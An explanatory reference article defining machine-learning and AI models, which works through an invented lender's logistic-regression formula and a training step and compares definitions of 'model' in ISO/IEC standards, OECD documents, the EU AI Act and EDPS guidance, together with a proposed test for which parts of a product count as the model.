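# AI models as mathematical representations: definition, use in prediction and decisions, and how to check what a model has learned

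## What a machine-learning model is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical representation that captures the patterns in its training data in a set of parameters. This definition follows the *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems*, issued in November 2025 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Banks use such models to assess credit risk, hospitals use them to read X-rays, and chatbots run on very large ones.

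In this definition, *mathematical* means that the model is a calculation that takes in numbers, combines them using a formula, and produces a number or a long row of numbers. A photograph or a paragraph has to be converted into numbers first. *Representation* means that the calculation stands in for something else, such as the relationship between borrowers' circumstances and default. The *parameters*, also known as weights, are the numbers inside the formula that stay the same from one case to the next. *Patterns* are regularities across many cases, such as a higher rate of default among people who have missed payments before. *Capture* is the loosest term. It means that some procedure has adjusted the parameters until the formula's outputs fit the data, but the pattern may not be true or useful. The guidance refers to "training personal data" because its readers have data-protection duties,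 but the definition also covers models trained on other data, such as weather records.

"Learning" means only that adjustment of numbers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the vocabulary standard from the two main international standards bodies, uses words like "learning", "knowledge" and "decisions" throughout, but its introduction states that they are not intended to anthropomorphize AI systems.

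People often use "algorithm", "model" and "AI system" interchangeably, which makes it hard to say exactly what a company has built or bought. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The trained model is the resulting formula, with its final values filled in. ISO's plain-language guide, *Machine learning (ML)*, uses the example of software that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The function that sorts the pictures is the model, and the method that tuned the function is the algorithm. An AI system combines one or more models with the interface and other software that let them receive inputs and deliver outputs. The EDPS guidance gives the example of a voice translator, which may contain one model that turns speech into text, another that translates the text and a third that turns the translation back into speech.

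### An invented lender

Suppose that a lender wants the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. (The lender, the applicants and their numbers are invented.) The model takes two facts about each applicant: the share of income that goes on debt, counted in tens of percentage points, so that 30% counts as 3, and the number of payments the applicant missed last year. It first computes a score,

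z = −3 + 0.4 × (debt share) + 0.9 × (missed payments)

and then turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where e is the constant 2.718. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the same two formulas to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

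The model has three parameters: −3, 0.4 and 0.9. The second formula has no parameters. Its S-shaped curve converts z, which can be any number, into a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

An applicant with a debt share of 30% and one missed payment has z = −3 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.9, which gives p = 0.289. With the same debts and no missed payment, z is −1.8 and p is 0.142. Running a finished model on a new case is called *inference*. Microsoft's training page *Machine learning models* describes training as defining the function and inference as using it. The output is only a prediction, and the lender still has to choose the cut-off above which it refuses applicants.

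A person can interpret the parameters of a model this small. The score z is the logarithm of the odds of default, which are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Each missed payment therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, and each ten-point increase in debt share multiplies them by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Someone with no debts and no missed payments has z = −3, which means a chance of default of just under 5%.

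### One step of training

Training needs past cases with known outcomes, here earlier loans that ended in default (y = 1) or repayment (y = 0). It also needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. The usual loss for probabilities is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose the first applicant got the loan and defaulted. The model had given default a probability of 0.289, so the loss is −ln 0.289 = 1.24. If the applicant had repaid, the probability of the true outcome would have been 0.711 and the loss would have been 0.34. The loss is zero when the model gives the true outcome a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

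The algorithm then works out, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up a little. These slopes together make up the *gradient*. For logistic regression Jurafsky and Martin give a very simple expression for each slope: (p − y) multiplied by the input that the parameter multiplies. Here p − y is 0.289 − 1 = −0.711. The constant has no input of its own and counts as multiplying 1. All three slopes come out negative, so raising any of the parameters would lower the loss. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter against its slope, by the slope times a small number, the *learning rate*. At a rate of 0.01 the step looks like this:

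| Parameter | Before | Input | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3 | 1 | −0.711 | −2.993 |
| Weight on debt share | 0.4 | 3 | −2.133 | 0.421 |
| Weight on missed payments | 0.9 | 1 | −0.711 | 0.907 |

With the new parameters, the model predicts p = 0.305 for the same applicant, and the loss on this one loan falls from 1.24 to 1.19.

The step also changes the model's predictions for people who had no part in it. The prediction for the applicant with the same debts and no missed payment rises from 0.142 to 0.151. The model holds no record of the first applicant. It holds only three numbers, which it uses for every applicant, so when one person's default raises those numbers, it raises them for everyone. This is a very small example of capturing a pattern in a set of parameters.

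One loan is poor evidence. If the applicant had repaid, the step would have gone the other way and lowered p to 0.283. Training therefore goes through the loans repeatedly until the loss stops falling. It takes them either one at a time in random order or in batches, averaging the slopes over each batch (Jurafsky and Martin mention 512 or 1,024 examples as typical). The adjustments from individual loans partly cancel, leaving those that reflect what the loans have in common.

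Larger inputs produce larger training steps, because the slope depends on the input. Suppose the lender had entered the debt share as 30 instead of 3 and used a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.4. Every prediction would be the same, but one step at the same learning rate would move the first applicant's probability from 0.289 to 0.996. Developers guard against such jumps by putting the inputs on comparable scales and trying different learning rates. The learning rate is a number that somebody has to choose. Such numbers are called *hyperparameters* to distinguish them from the parameters that are set during training.

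### From three parameters to billions

For logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent can find it from any starting values. A neural network is, roughly, many logistic regressions stacked in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Its loss has many dips, so training may settle in one that is not the deepest.

A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is a neural network, and developers train its billions of parameters with the same kind of step. The model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the text already contains the correct next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Large Language Models* (2026), the text so far is "So long and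 thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the next token in the training text is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. This is the same formula used to score the lender's model on the defaulted loan, and the gradient again gives the direction in which to move each parameter.

Steps of the same kind can still differ in their details. A Manning chapter on pretraining, for example, uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Next-token prediction on a vast body of text, called *pretraining*, is also only the first stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two more. Developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss, and then adjust it to produce the answers people prefer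 over the ones they reject, usually with a reward-based method. All of these stages affect the parameters of a finished chatbot model.

Typing a question into the chatbot normally changes none of those parameters. The question is an input, like the applicant's debt share and missed payments. The chatbot produces its reply by running inference many times. Each time, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. The calculation then runs again on the longer text.

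### Data for training, tuning and testing

A low loss on the training loans is weak evidence that the model will predict well on new loans, because training adjusted the parameters to fit those outcomes. Developers therefore divide their data. With 10,000 past loans, the lender might use 8,000 as *training data*, from which the algorithm sets the parameters. Another 1,000 might serve as *validation data*, which the developers use to compare versions of the model and to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate. The EDPS guidance describes a common use of validation data called early stopping, in which training stops as soon as results on that data begin to get worse.

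The last 1,000 loans are *test data*, which the developers keep back to measure the final model. ISO/IEC define test data as disjoint from both of the other sets, and the separation is easy to lose. A developer who sees a poor test result, changes the model and tests again on the same loans has turned them into validation data in all but name. (The word "validation" is awkward here. Validation of a product means gathering evidence that it is fit for its intended use, which is a much bigger job than tuning a model on 1,000 loans.)

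*Generalisation* is good performance on cases that were not in the training data. It is the purpose of training, since the lender already knows how the old loans turned out. *Overfitting* is a failure to generalise that occurs when the parameters fit both the regularities in the training data and its accidents. ISO describes the usual symptom as impressive results in training and poor ones on new data.

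### Learned models and models written by hand

A model need not come from data in this way. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is a Model?* begins with the wider sense of the word, a simplified representation of a real-world system. An equation of motion is a model in that sense. If air resistance is small enough to ignore, a stone dropped from rest falls ½ × g × t² metres in t seconds. Near the ground g is 9.81, so the stone falls 19.6 metres in two seconds. Like the lender's formula, this equation has a parameter, but its form follows from a theory of force and acceleration, and g is a physical quantity that anybody can measure in other ways. The lender has no theory of default from which 0.9 follows, and uses that number because it made the formula fit the old loans.

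The difference between the two models matters when circumstances change. Replacing g with 1.62 shows that the stone would fall 3.2 metres on the Moon, without anyone having to drop stones there. But if the lender starts lending to students, its model doesn't indicate which of the three parameters should change, or by how much. The lender will need records of student loans to find out.

People also write models by hand where no theory is available. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a rule that counts a review as favourable if it contains the word "love", unless "don't" comes just before. Anyone can read this rule and see what it does. But Jurafsky and Martin point out that such rules are fragile when the data change, and that in many tasks the clues interact in too many ways for a person to write them all down. People design part of a learned model too. Somebody at the lender chose the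 two inputs and the S-shaped curve, and training only set the numbers. In large neural networks, training determines more of the model, including which features of the input it uses.

A formula does not always show whether it is a machine-learning model, because that depends on where its numbers came from. The EDPS guidance gives an example of an AI model that prices a house at 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postal code. An experienced estate agent could have written the same formula without a data set, just as a loan officer could have chosen −3, 0.4 and 0.9 by judgement.

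## How standards and laws define an AI model

Whether a formula counts as an AI model depends on where its numbers came from and whose definition applies. Standards bodies and governments use the term "AI model" for different things, and some use it without defining it. The definition can affect a company's legal duties. For example, the EU's AI Act places some obligations on providers of models and others on providers of systems, so a company has to know which it supplies.

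Three examples are useful for comparing definitions of an AI model. The first is a rule that a loan officer writes from experience, which predicts default for anyone who missed two or more payments last year. The second is the invented lender's formula, with its three fitted parameters. The third is a large language model. Almost every definition covers the language model, and almost all the disagreement is about whether the loan officer's rule counts.

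### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines "model" as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, which may be a system, an entity, a phenomenon, a process or data (entry 3.1.23). The committee adapted this definition from ISO/IEC 18023-1, a 2006 simulation standard, by adding "or data".

The addition makes the definition much easier for a machine-learning product to satisfy, because the lender's formula only has to represent its past loans. Otherwise, the lender would have to claim that the formula represents borrowers, or the process by which they default, and a critic could dispute that. But under the broader definition, calling a formula a model doesn't imply that it represents anything outside the data set. If a clerk had recorded half the defaults as repayments, a formula fitted to those records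 would still qualify as a model because it would represent the records.

The entry is also broad because it doesn't mention training, parameters, inputs or outputs. A globe counts as a model because it is a physical representation of an entity. The loan officer's rule also counts, since it represents in logical form how people come to default. The committee plainly meant to include such rules, because the vocabulary has to serve people who build either "symbolic AI" or "subsymbolic AI". ISO/IEC describe symbolic AI as AI whose techniques and models manipulate symbols according to explicitly defined rules. In subsymbolic AI, models encode information implicitly and can derive it from experience or raw data.

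Entry 3.3.7 defines the narrower term "machine learning model" as a mathematical construct. A construct need not represent anything, so this definition leaves open what, if anything, the model represents. The term is narrower because "machine learning", in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, means optimising a model's parameters through computational techniques. The lender did that and the loan officer did not, so the lender's formula is a machine learning model and the officer's rule is only a model.

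The companion standard ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), describes a machine-learning system under four headings, which are task, model, data and tools. Its introduction mentions two ways of developing such systems, by fitting them to training data or by improving their performance through a reward. Definitions that mention only training data can therefore be a poor fit for a model that learned a game by playing it.

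ISO's less formal writing is less precise. Its plain-language guide distinguishes the cat-sorting function from the method that tuned it, but also describes a machine learning model as "an algorithm or mathematical representation", which confuses the two again. A person drafting a contract should cite the numbered entry in the standard and use the guide only for background.

The 2022 vocabulary has no entry for "AI model". The phrase appears in a note on data sets, with a cross-reference to the entry for "model". So the committee seems to have thought of an AI model as a model, in the general sense, that is part of an AI.

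A draft amendment on generative AI would fill the gap by defining "AI model" as "model used in an AI system". ISO/IEC (2025) put it to a vote between August and November 2025. The proposed definition depends on what counts as an AI system, which the standard defines as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Taken literally, it would make the loan officer's rule an AI model once someone had programmed it into the lender's software, where it produces forecasts for an objective that people set, but not while the rule existed only on paper.

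The same draft defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. A note allows for uses that involve no generative AI, so a foundation model does not have to produce text or images. The draft also defines a "large language model" as a machine learning model that "encodes the functioning of natural language" with a large number of parameters, but it does not specify how many parameters count as large.

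These entries are not yet settled. The draft carries a warning that it may change and may not be referred to as an international standard before publication. In April 2026 the catalogue page for the amendment to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) still listed it as unpublished, with a publication date of 17 March 2027. Work on a second amendment to the same document began in October 2025.

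The 2022 standard also has a corrected version, dated December 2025. The foreword of the French text, ISO/IEC's *Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), lists only corrections to the translation from English. A careful citation of entry 3.1.23 includes the year of the standard and indicates whether it refers to the corrected version.

### The OECD's three accounts

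Many official definitions outside the ISO family come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI principles date from 2019. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced these definitions back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

Russell and Norvig describe agents, which perceive and act on their surroundings. An agent often cannot observe everything that matters. A kitchen camera, for example, cannot record food going off inside a closed fridge. Some agents therefore contain a model of the world, which predicts changes they cannot see and the likely effects of actions they might take. Another part of the agent uses these predictions to choose what to do.

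In *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019), the OECD's expert group kept most of this account. It defined a model as an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment of an AI system". People or automated tools could build one from data or expert knowledge, so the loan officer's rule also counted as a model. The group used a separate term, "operational logic", for the step from the system's inputs to its outputs. It did not define "actionable". Sun and colleagues take the word to mean that the representation can inform actions, and they warn that research on learning agents uses "actionable representation" in a narrower technical sense.

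Credit scoring was hard to classify from the start. The expert group listed three elements of an AI system: sensors, operational logic, and actuators, which act on the environment. Sun and colleagues point out that, read strictly, this definition excludes software that computes a credit score, because a member of the bank's staff approves or refuses the loan. The group's diagram avoided this problem by allowing sensors and actuators to be human. But the lender's AI system would then include the employee who sends out the refusal letters, which is not how most people use the term.

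The OECD's 2022 *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* defined "AI model" as a separate term. The wording barely changed, with a model still described as an actionable representation, now of the system's "external context or environment". The new diagram replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model". It also combined several neighbouring boxes, which the OECD described as an effort to simplify the framework.

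As a result, the text and the diagram describe different objects. By the text's definition, the lender's model is the formula, which represents borrowers, one part of the environment. By the diagram's, the model is everything between the application form and the answer, including the cut-off above which the lender refuses people. In a similar example from Sun and colleagues, a recommendation model represents what users like, but the system around it also collects live data and applies business rules, such as paid promotions, before showing a recommendation.

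They also object to the OECD's statement that a model "interacts" with its environment. In a program that plays a game, the model computes a probability for each possible move, and the surrounding software makes the move. This objection seems right, and it also applies to the lender, whose formula did not itself refuse anyone. It matters in practice because a company that accepts the OECD's wording may attribute to the model what its own engineers built around it.

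By 2024 the emphasis had moved. In the explanatory memorandum on its updated definition of an AI system, the OECD described an AI model as a core component of the system "used to make inferences from inputs to produce outputs". It added that a model's parameters change during the build phase and usually stay fixed after deployment. Yet the older ideas did not go away. Sun and colleagues found five senses of the term in that one memorandum:

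- a component of an AI system, the part used to make inferences;
- a representation, with ISO/IEC's entry for "model" quoted in support;
- an input-output function, such as a decision tree or a neural network;
- a world model, which represents how the environment changes, so that the system can compare the likely consequences of its actions;
- a policy or a Q-function. A policy assigns an action to each situation, and a Q-function assigns each available action a score, the total reward to expect after taking it.

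The policy and the Q-function are odd members of the list because engineers call the systems that rely on them "model-free", meaning that the systems have no world model. The OECD nonetheless counts the policy as an AI model "in the more general sense of an input-output function". Sun and colleagues suggest that the OECD noticed that many modern systems had no model in its original sense, and broadened the term to include them.

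They also call the five senses conflicting, which is partly fair, but a single object can satisfy several of them at once. The lender's formula is the component that makes the inferences, a representation of past loans, and a function from two inputs to one output. These descriptions don't contradict each other because they cover different aspects of the formula.

The conflict is over who or what chooses the action. The lender's formula is close to a small world model, since it predicts what would follow if the lender granted the loan. The cut-off is the lender's policy. An engineer could merge the two into one function that takes in the application and outputs "grant" or "refuse". Under the 2024 memorandum, both the original formula and the merged function are AI models, so the same term covers a calculation that informs a decision and one that makes it. Anyone working out who is responsible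 for a refusal will want separate terms for the two.

The OECD did not try to settle such questions. It acknowledged that people interpret the word "model" differently and stated that its definition of an AI system intentionally leaves liability aside. That is reasonable for a non-binding document, but it causes difficulty when legislators use its terms in a law that has to assign duties.

### The gap in the EU's AI Act

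The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses almost all of the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the OECD had revised partly to align with the EU legislation then under way. Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew on the OECD's 2019 text and the ISO/IEC vocabulary for its own definition in 2023.

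The EU AI Act does not define "AI model", but it uses the term to define a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63) defines this as "an AI model" that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many downstream systems.

The lack of a definition of "AI model" hardly matters to the company behind a chatbot. Nobody doubts that its language model is one, so the argument will be about whether it is general enough to count as general-purpose. The lender's formula does one task, so it is not a general-purpose AI model on any reading, and Article 3 does not settle whether it is an AI model at all. The lender would do better to ask whether its whole product is an AI system, which the Act does define.

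The EDPS noticed the gap and supplied the definition that opens this reference, based on parameters and training data. Its footnote to that sentence cites ISO/IEC 22989 as defining "an AI model", but the words it quotes are from entry 3.1.23, which defines "model". The slip is understandable, because ISO/IEC's own entry for "AI model" refers readers to 3.1.23. ISO/IEC's definition is broader and covers every model that fits the EDPS's. The officer's rule and the globe are models under ISO/IEC's definition but not AI models under the EDPS's, which requires training data and fitted parameters.

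The EDPS's definition also has limited authority. The EDPS issued the guidance for EU institutions as a data-protection supervisor, and expressly not as a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. A company can borrow the definition for its clear wording, but it cannot cite the guidance as proof of what the Act means.

### Wordings from the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, as Sun and colleagues quote it, described an "AI model" as turning inputs into outputs by "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". Its definition mentions neither representation nor patterns. Nearly anything that runs on a computer uses a computational technique, so this part of the definition covers both the officer's rule and the lender's formula.

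The order defined an AI system even more broadly, as any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part using AI". A spreadsheet with one AI feature would fit. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Sun and colleagues give the year as 2024), so the order no longer makes its definitions binding on anyone. Contracts and internal policies written during the fifteen months it was in force may still contain them.

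Two other American texts can apply to a company in place of the definitions above. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, regulates developers of the largest AI models. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, is the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on model risk. It predates most AI regulation and covers banks' models in general, so a lender's formula may fall outside a definition of AI and still count as a model under the bank supervisor's definition. A bank should check which guidance its supervisor currently has in force.

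### Representation or artefact

To see how typical these examples are, Sun and colleagues searched by hand for definitions in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents published up to October 2025, focusing on the EU, the United States and China. A native Mandarin speaker assessed and translated the Chinese texts. The team also searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates and papers about particular applications, they had 896 records, of which 37 met their criteria.

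The researchers screened 896 academic papers and drew their academic evidence from 37 of them, about 4%. Their abstract describes this as a systematic review of 896 papers.

Together the two searches produced 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, including explanations of "autonomous" and "intelligent" systems, and 43 definitions of AI models and related terms, including "machine learning model". The ratio of about two to one is approximate because the counts include these related terms and count a definition twice if it appeared in both searches. The ratio is consistent with the individual texts, since the AI Act, the OECD in 2019 and ISO/IEC in 2022 all defined the system without separately defining "AI model". The search for papers excluded work on specific fields such as medicine and education, so the review is a poor guide to how a single profession uses the term.

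Sun and colleagues sorted the definitions of a model into two broad classes. Some definitions treat it as a *representation*, which stands for something outside itself, such as the laws of the external world or the distribution of words in a body of text. Others treat it as an *artefact*, the thing that building or training produces, and specify it by its weights, parameters or architecture. (The architecture is the form of the calculation, such as how many layers a neural network has and how they connect.)

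Sorting the definitions into these classes takes some judgement. The EDPS's definition is in the representation class, but its phrase "in a set of parameters" describes an artefact. Sentences from the OECD's 2019 text serve as examples of both classes. The classes are better understood as two points a definition may emphasise than as mutually exclusive categories.

The artefact and representation senses of "model" call for different evidence. For example, a lender can show that its product contains a model in the artefact sense by producing the parameter file and the record of the training run. An auditor can confirm that both exist without knowing anything about credit. For the representation sense, the lender has to say what the model represents, and an auditor may disagree. The claim that it represents past loans is easy to support but of little use to someone who wants to know about future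 borrowers. It would be useful to know that the model represents the risk that a borrower will default, but that claim needs a good deal of testing.

The wording of a rule can likewise affect whether it counts as a model. "Expect default from anyone who missed two payments" is a claim about borrowers, so it represents something. "Refuse anyone who missed two payments" is an instruction, though a lender following it would refuse the same people. Only the first rule is clearly a model under a definition based on representation, but both are models in the OECD's input-output sense.

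The classes also treat later changes to a model differently. Developers commonly adjust a language model after pretraining so that it produces less of the offensive language found in its training text. This makes it a less faithful representation of that text, but nobody in the industry regards it as less of a model. Sun and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the working meaning of "model" has moved away from representation, at least for the largest models. It shows that developers no longer check for likeness to the training data before they use the word. It is weaker evidence that representation is no longer part of the meaning at all, because ISO/IEC's definition never required the representation to be accurate.

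Their proposed definitions follow the newer usage. Conceptually, they define an AI model as a computational construct that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs, and that forms the reasoning or knowledge core of an AI system. Their more concrete operational definition, which applies only to systems built on neural networks, is that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. This second definition is the basis of a test for sorting the components of a product.

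### Choosing a definition

If the statute, contract or supervisory letter that creates a duty defines "AI model", that definition governs, even if engineers would define the term differently. If the document uses the term without defining it, as the AI Act does, it is sensible for a company to record which definition it has adopted and check whether its product would be classified the same way under one or two others. The choice of definition hardly matters if the classification stays the same, but if it changes, the company needs legal advice, preferably before a regulator raises the issue.

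Some definitions are also easier to apply than others. Drawing on work about legal drafting, Sun and colleagues propose that a non-specialist should be able to apply a legal definition from its text alone, by looking for features that people can observe or document. ISO/IEC's definition of "model" is hard to apply this way, because a document can show that a formula exists but not that it represents anything. The EDPS's definition is easier to apply because training data and parameters leave records, although "captures" is vague. The OECD calls a model a "core component" but gives no way to tell which components are core.

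The rest of this reference uses the narrow meaning of "AI model", a mathematical function whose parameters were set by training on data, because it is the most useful for technical work. This meaning excludes the loan officer's rule, since the checks that follow, on test data, shortcuts and memorised examples, only make sense for something that learned from data.

It is a mistake to change definitions partway through an argument. A vendor might sell the officer's rule as an "AI model" and be correct under ISO/IEC's broad entry. A buyer who has the EDPS's definition in mind would then wrongly assume that training data exist, that some data were held back for testing, and that the vendor can report an error rate. The buyer can avoid this by asking which definition the vendor means and, if it comes from a standard, which entry.

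The table shows how each definition applies to the three cases if the lender has programmed the officer's rule into its software and the language model is the finished one used in a chatbot.

| Definition | Officer's rule | Lender's formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model", ISO/IEC 22989, entry 3.1.23 | Yes, a logical representation of how people come to default | Yes, it represents past loans | Yes, if it still represents its training text |
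| "Machine learning model", ISO/IEC 22989, entry 3.3.7 | No, nobody optimised any parameters | Yes | Yes |
| "AI model", ISO/IEC draft amendment | Yes, if the lender's software is an AI system | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| OECD 2019 and 2022, representation of the environment | Yes, expert knowledge is an accepted source | Yes, borrowers are part of the environment | Doubtful |
| OECD 2024, component that makes inferences | Probably, as a decision tree with one branch | Yes | Yes |
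| AI Act, "general-purpose AI model" | No | No, it does one task | Yes, if it is competent at a wide range of tasks |
| EDPS | No, it has no training data | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded), technique and outputs only | Yes, running it is a computational technique | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, operational definition | No | Fits the wording, but is outside the stated scope of neural networks | Yes |

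## Deciding which parts of a product are the model

A validator has to decide what to test before running any tests. The invented lender's formula, for example, uses the number of payments an applicant missed last year. Suppose an engineer connects the software to a new credit bureau whose counts go back two years. For an applicant with a debt share of 30% who missed one payment last year and one the year before, the formula now receives a 2 instead of a 1. This raises the score from −0.9 to 0 and the predicted chance of default from 0.289 to 0.5. The formula's three parameters haven't changed, so the lender's old test results still apply to it, but not to the product as a whole.

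Evidence about a product can also fail to apply to the model inside it. Suppose the lender's software refuses anyone with three or more missed payments before it runs the formula. The product might do very well in a test, but the test wouldn't measure the formula's predictions for those people. A second company that bought the formula without the rule would be using it on applicants it had never been tested on.

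Products built on language models have many more parts that can change in this way. Say the lender buys an assistant that answers customers' questions about loans. Tests of the language model alone don't cover the assistant after somebody rewrites its instructions. A good result for the assistant may be due to a filter that the vendor's next product lacks.

### The component test

Sun and colleagues designed an operational definition to decide which parts of a product are the model. Under this definition, the model is the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. The interface and the configuration that connects the parts belong to the surrounding system.

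They derived the definition from the OECD's 2024 description of a model, which they turned into three criteria for deciding whether a part belongs to it:

- the part is a core component that the system uses to make inferences;
- it consists of parameters that change during training;
- those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment.

They take "core" to mean necessary for inference. A "component" must be part of the system's configuration, so numbers that exist only during a calculation don't count.

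The assistant's weights meet all three criteria, but its architecture doesn't, because people designed it and training didn't change it. Sun and colleagues include the architecture in the model anyway, since parameters can't compute anything without it. Likewise, the lender's −3, 0.4 and 0.9 give no prediction without the formula that uses them.

Much of the rest of the assistant is not part of the model because it contains no trained parameters. The *user prompt* is the text that the customer types. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while turning that text into output, and they disappear afterwards. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions, such as "answer only questions about loans", that the developer writes and the software adds to every conversation. A *retrieval database* stores documents, perhaps the lender's current interest rates, from which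 the software copies relevant passages into the model's input.

The *temperature* is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Changing it does not change the model's weights. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "that" had 0.08, so "all" was 5.5 times as likely. If those figures are for a temperature of 1, "all" becomes about 30 times as likely at 0.5 and only about 2.3 times as likely at 2.

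A *low-rank adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a finished model, whose weights stay frozen. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. The developer can train two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original matrix. Together the thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use by itself. The base model with the adapter is therefore a different model from the base model alone, and test results for one may not hold for the other.

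The same reasoning applies to *mixture-of-experts* networks, in which some layers contain several sub-networks, called "experts", and a trained router picks a few of them to process each token. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as one model if they produce a single inference together and can't produce it separately. The router and all the experts are therefore one model, including any experts the router doesn't pick for a particular question. By this rule, a product that sends easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one contains two language models, since either could answer alone.

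### The output filter

An output filter checks the assistant's reply before the customer sees it. If the filter is a list of banned words, it has no trained parameters and is outside the model. A filter trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text does have trained parameters, which stay fixed after deployment. It is harder to decide whether such a filter is "core", because the language model can produce a reply without it but the product's final output depends on it.

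Under their three criteria, Sun and colleagues answer "maybe". They then simplify the test to require only that a part be a component of the system and consist of trained parameters. This drops the word "core" and makes a learned filter part of the model. Later in the paper, however, they class output filters and guardrails as system-level components.

Their rule about trained parts that work together gives a better answer, which is that a learned filter is a second model within the same system. The filter can judge any text, including text that a person wrote, so it produces its own inference. The validator should measure how many harmful replies the filter lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks, and then test the filter and the language model together.

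The table applies the original three criteria and treats a learned filter as a second model.

| Part of the assistant | Core component for inference? | Trained parameters? | Usually fixed after deployment? | Part of the language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by a separate argument |
| User prompt | No, it is an input | No | Not parameters | No |
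| Activations | No, they are passing results | No | Not parameters | No |
| System prompt | Arguable, it is a stored input | No | Not parameters | No |
| Retrieval database | It can be | No, it holds data | Not parameters | No |
| Temperature | No, it is a setting | No | Not parameters | No |
| Output filter | Unclear | Only if learned | Yes, if learned | No, but a learned filter is a model too |
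| Low-rank adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Parts outside the model can matter as much to a customer as the weights do. A test record for the assistant should identify the versions of the weights and any adapter, the system prompt, the temperature, the filter, and the contents of the database on the day of the test. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether the result still applies.

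### Weak points in the proposal

Sun and colleagues limited the definition to neural networks because they think these systems most need regulation, but the wording often works for other learned models too. In a decision tree, for example, training determines both the arrangement of the branches and the thresholds at each one, so parameters are hard to separate from architecture. This doesn't affect what counts as the model, because both are part of it.

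Vendors often sell weights, a system prompt and safety filters as one product and call the whole bundle a "model". Sun and colleagues trace this confusion through the companies' documentation. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also describes product-level safety filtering. A buyer who tests such a product over the internet is usually testing the bundle, and should ask the vendor where it draws the boundary between the model and the other parts, and whether it can change those parts without notice. It would help if providers stated this boundary in their documentation, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

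They also include training data in the model's scope because the data directly shape the parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their own test, since training data are neither trained parameters nor a component of the finished system. If the lender deleted its 8,000 training loans, the formula would still give the same predictions. The learning rate also shaped the parameters, but it isn't part of the model.

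The claim makes more sense as one about responsibility. A complaint about training data concerns whoever trained the model, while a complaint about documents in a retrieval database concerns whoever runs the system. Sun and colleagues apply it in this way to Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority restricted the service, but part of its objection was to the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. (Whether the parameters still contain such data is a separate question.)

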